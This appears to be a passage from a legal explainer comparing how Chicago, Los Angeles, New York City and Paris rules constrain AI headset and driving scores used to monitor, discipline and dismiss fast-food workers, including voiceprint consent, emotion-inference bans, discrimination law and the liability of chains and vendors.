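Illinois has a stricter law for voiceprints, which are measurements that can identify a person by voice. The state's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires written notice and a signed release before a company collects them. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or deliberate one. An ordinary recording is not a voiceprint, and software can count phrases without making one. But if the Chicago franchisee's software recognises workers by their voices to decide whose score to change, the franchisee needs a signed release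 from each of them.

A scoring system that takes voiceprints may need releases from customers as well as workers. In 2022 a federal judge in Illinois let a drive-through customer pursue a claim that McDonald's voice-ordering software had taken a voiceprint. If a system took voiceprints from 25 workers and 10,000 customers without releases, the workers' claims would come to $25,000 at the lower rate of $1,000 each, and the customers' to $10 million. Identifying workers by their headset logins is much safer.

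One of the best-known cases under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act involves White Castle, a hamburger chain that required workers to scan their fingerprints to see their pay stubs and use its computers. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that every scan was a separate violation, and White Castle estimated that it could owe $17 billion. The state legislature changed the law the next year so that repeated scans of one person count as one violation.

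In France, a worker's consent is a weak basis for recording, since an employee can't easily refuse. The employer has to show that the monitoring is justified and proportionate. In its guidance on telephone calls, the French data protection authority, the CNIL, opposes permanent or systematic recording of employees unless a law requires it. The Paris franchisee would therefore struggle to defend recording every order, and could more easily defend recording a small sample for training.

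### Telling workers about the score

Illinois HB 3773, which amended the state's Human Rights Act, has been in effect since 1 January 2026, according to AI Law Tracker. It requires employers to notify employees when they use AI for decisions such as discipline, discharge or promotion. The Chicago franchisee therefore has to tell its staff about the headset score before using it to issue warnings.

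New York State requires employers that monitor telephone calls, email or internet use to give new hires written notice and get a signed acknowledgement. That wording doesn't obviously cover drive-through headsets, but a notice costs so little that the New York franchisee is better off giving one than paying a lawyer to find out whether it's required.

California's privacy law requires the businesses it covers to tell employees what personal information they collect. From 1 January, the automated-decision rules announced in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) also require a fuller notice. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) explains that this notice must describe how the system affects the decision, what the human's role is, and what rights the person has.

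Many franchisees will be too small for these rules to apply. The rules cover a business if its annual revenue exceeds about $28 million, if it handles the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or if it earns most of its revenue by selling or sharing such information. If each restaurant took in $1.6 million a year, a franchisee would exceed the revenue threshold with 18 restaurants. A smaller franchisee could still be covered if it handled enough customers' information through a loyalty app.

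A covered employer may also have to write a risk assessment. According to the Workplace Privacy Report, profiling employees through "systematic observation" can trigger this requirement, and the law counts precise location as sensitive information. The requirement can therefore apply to delivery tracking as well as headsets. A Los Angeles store that uses GPS to score its drivers will probably need an assessment, even if a manager makes every decision.

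French law forbids collecting information about an employee with a device the employee doesn't know about. In companies with at least 50 employees, management must also consult the elected staff committee before introducing monitoring. A franchisee of that size that installed the headsets before consulting the committee would break the law.

### Inferring emotion

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. For a large company, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets the ban as covering inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice. One banned use it describes is a call centre using voice recognition to track its employees' anger. The guidelines don't bind courts, but they are the best available indication of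 how regulators will read the law.

On that reading, the ban covers scoring warmth from the pitch of a worker's voice but not counting "merci" in a transcript. The guidelines allow emotion recognition used only for the worker's own training, if the results don't reach human resources and can't affect the worker's assessment or promotion. The act treats fatigue as a physical state rather than an emotion, so Article 5 doesn't ban cameras that warn sleepy drivers.

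California will soon have its own ban. The signed text of AB 1883 prohibits AI surveillance tools that make inferences or predictions about "an individual's emotional state" (GovBuddy, *AB 1883*, 2026). It sets no start date, so the ban should take effect on 1 January, the state's default according to a law firm's alert, *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg reads the ban as narrow, and the text supports this because it leaves employers free to use other monitoring.

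California's wording is broader than the Commission's reading of Article 5 in one respect, because it isn't limited to biometric data. If a language model reads a transcript and labels the worker "irritated", that is probably outside Article 5 because the model used only text, but it looks unlawful in California. A simple phrase count should be lawful under both, though if it is called a "friendliness score", someone could argue that the company is judging how workers feel.

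Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026) reproduces the governor's announcement of the new laws, which also ban workplace surveillance tools, such as cameras and microphones, in bathrooms. The ban may not help a driver whose bathroom visit adds to a delay recorded by a tracker in the car.

### Showing that a score discriminates

Title VII of the federal Civil Rights Act covers practices that look neutral but disadvantage people of one race, sex, religion or national origin more than others. Lawyers call this disparate impact. The worker must first identify the practice and prove its effect. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and necessary to the business. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refused a less harmful alternative.

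Under a common rule of thumb, a pass rate for one group that is less than 80% of another group's usually counts as initial evidence of disparate impact. Suppose a franchisee has 50 workers who grew up speaking English and 50 immigrants who didn't. If 45 of the first group and 32 of the second score at least 70 on the headset system, the pass rates are 90% and 64%. The second rate is only 71% of the first, which is below the 80% threshold.

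A single worker can't calculate this, because the employer has everybody's scores. But once a lawsuit gets far enough for the worker's lawyers to obtain them, the franchisee would be in a difficult position, because it would have to show that the phrases matter to the business. Burger King, for one, hasn't published evidence that higher friendliness scores go with happier customers. The worker could also propose the obvious alternative of having a person check a sample of the recordings.

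Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, a worker who stammers can ask for a reasonable adjustment, such as being left out of the score, without relying on group statistics. The employer has to agree unless the adjustment would cause undue hardship, which excusing one person from a phrase count would rarely do.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, moved to close complaints that relied on that theory. Title VII itself didn't change, so workers can still sue, but they have to pay for the evidence or find a lawyer who will.

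State law has therefore become more important. Illinois HB 3773 makes it a civil rights violation to use AI that "has the effect" of discriminating in discipline or discharge, so a Chicago worker doesn't have to prove intent. California's civil rights regulator adopted rules on automated systems that took effect in October 2025. Under these rules, a tool that analyses tone of voice may discriminate by race, national origin or disability, and an employer's testing for bias is relevant to its defence. Employers must also keep the records for four years, which makes it riskier for the Los Angeles franchisee to delete the data behind a warning, even though deleting recordings quickly is better for privacy.

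### Disciplining or dismissing on a score

In most of the United States an employer can dismiss a worker for any reason that isn't specifically illegal. Corrin Kearney delivers pizzas in Texas, where an employer can generally dismiss a driver legally over a DriveScore of 84, even if the score is inaccurate. The driver's best argument there would usually be discrimination, but lowering a score because someone braked hard at a junction isn't discrimination.

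New York City is the clearest exception. Its just-cause law protects workers, including delivery workers, at fast-food chains with at least 30 restaurants nationally, after a probation period of up to 30 days. Except in cases of serious misconduct or a genuine economic need to cut staff, the employer has to use progressive discipline under a written policy before firing a worker, and can't count warnings more than a year old. The employer has to prove just cause, and an arbitrator or court considers whether the worker knew the rule and had adequate training, whether the rule was reasonable and consistently applied, and whether the employer investigated fairly.

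That test doesn't forbid a score, but three automatic warnings from a headset would be poor evidence of a fair investigation, particularly if nobody had listened to an order. The law also treats a cut of 15% or more in a worker's hours as a discharge, so the New York franchisee can't avoid the law by taking away shifts instead. Restaurant groups challenged the law, and a federal appeals court upheld it in 2024. A separate city law requires a bias audit before an employer uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion, so the franchisee would have to check whether it applies before using the score to choose shift leaders.

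California needed two attempts to adopt a similar protection. The first, SB 7, would have stopped businesses from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools", HR Dive reported.

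SB 947 became law on 30 September 2026, and its final text is in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). From July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on one must have a person corroborate the result, using the underlying data or other information such as a supervisor's evaluation. The employer can't use a result that the reviewer fails to corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

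The worker then gets a separate written notice in plain language, with the name or number of somebody to contact, and can ask for a description of the data behind the decision. Once a worker or official shows that the employer used such a system, the employer has to prove that it followed the rules or didn't primarily rely on the score. A lockout imposed by software alone would plainly be illegal, as would an automatic warning for everyone who scores below 70.

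The corroboration rule may protect drivers less than it appears to. A manager who checks an emergency stop against the underlying data will find that the car did brake hard, and may consider the flag confirmed. The word "misleading" protects drivers better, because a reviewer who learns that a child ran into the road should conclude that the flag is misleading. But the reviewer has to ask the driver what happened, which the law doesn't explicitly require.

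SB 947 leaves some cases uncertain. Its definition covers scores from "data analytics" as well as AI, but excludes calculators and databases. A vendor whose product subtracts points from 100 for each fault might claim to sell a calculator, though that argument looks weak because the software also detects the faults. The law doesn't define discipline, so a worker who loses Friday night shifts over a score may have to argue that this was a punishment. Withholding a bonus for a low score is probably outside the law unless it is a disciplinary measure.

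California's privacy rules cover more kinds of decision, including decisions about compensation (Faegre Drinker, 2025). But they apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* explains that a decision falls outside the rules if a reviewer understands the output, weighs it with other information and has authority to change the result. A captain who has to write up every driver scoring below 85 lacks that authority. A large franchisee in Los Angeles can therefore either give its captains that authority or, with some exceptions, offer workers an opt-out or an appeal to somebody who has it.

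Colorado's law will also apply to many scores. Venable's *Colorado's New AI Law* (2026) lists tools that evaluate performance or support discipline and dismissal among the uses it may cover. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires employers to give notice before using a covered tool and to explain an adverse outcome, such as dismissal or a material cut in pay, within 30 days. A written warning alone might not count as an adverse outcome, and the act excludes "routine scheduling" that doesn't materially affect pay or access to work.

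A worker in Denver could then ask the employer to correct inaccurate personal data and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", to have a trained person reconsider the decision. The worker can't demand a correction to the score itself. If the software recorded a driver going 40 mph in a zone it wrongly listed as 25 mph, the driver could ask the store to correct the recorded speed limit, but would rely on the reviewer to recalculate the result.

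Under EU data protection law, a worker in Paris has a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the effects are significant. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can be such a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, producing a headset score may count as an automated decision even if a manager signs off on it. French law also requires a "real and serious" reason for dismissal, and a few missing greetings would rarely be one.

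The AI Act will add duties, because it classes systems that monitor and evaluate workers as high-risk. Those duties were originally set to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027, so the Paris franchisee should confirm the current date before signing a contract.

### Tracking workers who organise

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over pay or working conditions, with or without a union, so it covers two drivers who complain together about the cut-off. In 2022 Jennifer Abruzzo, then general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, warned in a memo that surveillance might break the law by "significantly impairing or negating employees' ability to engage in protected activity", as Chang reported. Her acting successor withdrew the memo in February 2025.

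The withdrawal changed what the Board's lawyers were likely to pursue, but it did not change the act. Long-standing decisions still forbid an employer to spy on organising or to introduce monitoring because workers have started to organise. A manager would be taking an obvious risk by searching headset transcripts for the word "union" or using GPS to see which drivers had parked outside a union meeting. California's SB 947 also bars employers from using an automated system to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and then acting against them for it.

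Supervisors don't have Section 7 protection, so driver captains may not have it either. The act counts someone as a supervisor if they use independent judgement to discipline others or to effectively recommend discipline. A captain who has to issue a write-up whenever the software shows 84 uses no judgement, and so may be better protected than one who decides each case.

### One headset in four cities

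| City | What the franchisee must do | What it may not do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | Tell staff that AI affects discipline; get releases for any voiceprints | Use a score that has a discriminatory effect | Dismissal on an accurate score that nobody has reviewed |
| Los Angeles | Get consent for private conversations; from July, corroborate scores and give written notice | Infer emotion with AI from January; discipline on the score alone from July | How much reliance is "primary" |
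| New York City | Train staff, investigate and use progressive discipline | Dismiss without just cause or a genuine economic reason | Whether an arbitrator would accept a phrase count as a reasonable standard |
| Paris | Inform staff and, in larger companies, consult their committee first | Infer emotion from voices; make significant decisions solely by software | How much recording is proportionate |

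The invented system breaks rules, or soon will, in three of the four cities. It is closest to lawful in Chicago, provided the franchisee tells staff about it and the scores don't disadvantage a protected group. A company that wanted one design for all four cities would do best to count phrases without analysing tone, identify workers by login, record only a sample, and have somebody listen to the orders before warning a worker. Reporting only team scores would be safer still, because most of the rules on decisions about individuals would no longer apply, though the emotion bans still would.

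### Liability of the chain, the franchisee and the vendor

The franchisee is usually the worker's employer, and therefore the defendant in a lawsuit over a dismissal. A chain that requires the software and sets the cut-off score might share the liability. SB 947 defines an employer as anyone who, directly or indirectly, "exercises control over the wages, hours, or working conditions of any person". AB 1883 uses nearly the same wording.

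These words may not cover a chain, although they look broad enough to. California's wage rules have long used the same definition, and in *Salazar v. McDonald's* (2019), a federal appeals court held that McDonald's didn't employ the workers at a franchisee's restaurants. The workers had claimed unpaid wages from McDonald's, partly because it had supplied software for scheduling and timekeeping, but the court found that its control was aimed at the quality of the food and service. A chain could say the same of a friendliness score.

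*Patterson v. Domino's Pizza* (2014) suggests where that defence might fail. The California Supreme Court held that Domino's wasn't liable for a franchisee's manager who allegedly harassed a worker. The franchisee hired, supervised and disciplined its own staff, and the court said a chain could be liable if it kept a general right to control those matters. Supplying a dashboard doesn't seem to give a chain that control. But a chain that told franchisees to write up everyone who scored below 70 would be taking over discipline, and its defence would be much weaker.

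Federal labour law is harder to use against a chain. Under the Board's 2020 standard, which stayed in force after a Texas court struck down a broader one, the chain must have substantial direct and immediate control over the workers' essential conditions. Workers therefore probably can't make the chain bargain over a formula it chose.

Colorado deals with software suppliers more directly. It calls a company that supplies a system a "developer" and a business that uses the system a "deployer". Drivosity would be a developer if a Denver store used DriveScore to dismiss drivers in a way that Drivosity intended or marketed. A chain that licenses its own platform to franchisees could also be a developer. Developers must give deployers a description of the system's known limitations and instructions for human review.

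In a discrimination case, Colorado courts will divide the fault between the tool's developer and the franchisee that uses it. The developer is liable only for uses that it intended, advertised or contracted for, so a franchisee that dismisses a worker using a tool sold strictly for coaching may be solely liable. The act also voids contract terms that make one party cover the other's liability for the other's own discriminatory acts. A franchisee therefore can't rely on a general promise from the developer to pay, and should ask for the documentation before January.

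The law on vendors is less settled outside Colorado. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a job applicant pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screens applications, on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. The same theory might apply to a company that scores existing workers, particularly if its software also imposes the lockout.

### The dispute over new rules

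Employers mainly object that the laws cover ordinary tools. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B* summarises an objection that the state's privacy rules could cover software that businesses have used for decades to analyse performance, track safety or calculate routine bonuses. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, also argued in comments on a draft that the agency was exceeding its authority and encroaching on the legislature. The agency replied that its definitions were within its powers and tailored to protecting privacy. *California's Long-Awaited Final Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Create New Compliance Challenges*, by Argento, Gordon and Ray, lawyers at the employers' firm Littler, describes even the final version as burdensome, though the rules generally apply only to medium and large businesses.

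The California Farm Bureau complained in *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) that SB 947 targets "low-risk applications" and creates legal risk. It also said that AB 1883 would severely restrain productivity monitoring, but the version Newsom signed restricts only emotion inference and the collection of neural data.

Supporters of these bills argue that workers lack a choice. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *AB 1883* (2026), argued that people shouldn't have to trade their privacy for a job. State senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 7 and SB 947, said in a release from his office that there were "no safeguards in place to prevent harm to workers". That is an overstatement, since discrimination law already applied, but it is roughly right for a careful driver with an unfair score.

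SB 947 addresses much of Newsom's objection to SB 7. Employers must give notice only after relying primarily on a score to punish a worker, so a restaurant that uses scores only for coaching has to do almost nothing to comply. The concessions also weakened the bill. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that earlier versions would have given workers a copy of 12 months of their data and let them sue for damages. The signed law gives them a description of the data and leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, although workers may be able to sue indirectly under a California statute that lets employees seek penalties for labour violations.

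Employers have a stronger complaint about timing in Colorado. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the attorney general's final rules would appear only shortly before the law takes effect on 1 January. The attorney general had promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but this doesn't bind anyone later. Crenshaw asked for at least 12 months after the final rules. A small franchisee could reasonably need some of that time to get documents from its vendor, though the act usually gives a business 60 days to fix a first violation if it can be fixed.

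The federal government may still intervene. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and criticised Colorado's by name. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but a court can block its enforcement. Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* reports that a federal court temporarily stopped enforcement of Colorado's earlier, broader act in April 2026, before the legislature replaced it. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan still expected the new Colorado law and California's privacy rules to start on 1 January.

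Enforcement may be the larger problem for workers. SB 947 carries a penalty of $500 per violation, so a store that issued two unlawful write-ups a week would owe $52,000 after a year, but only if someone investigated. California has shown that it can investigate employers. According to UC Riverside, its Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million in 2024 for more than 59,000 violations of a law on warehouse quotas. In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the notice and review rules. The attorney general's department received $46,190 for the new act's first budget year, based on an estimate that it would need two-fifths of one full-time employee.
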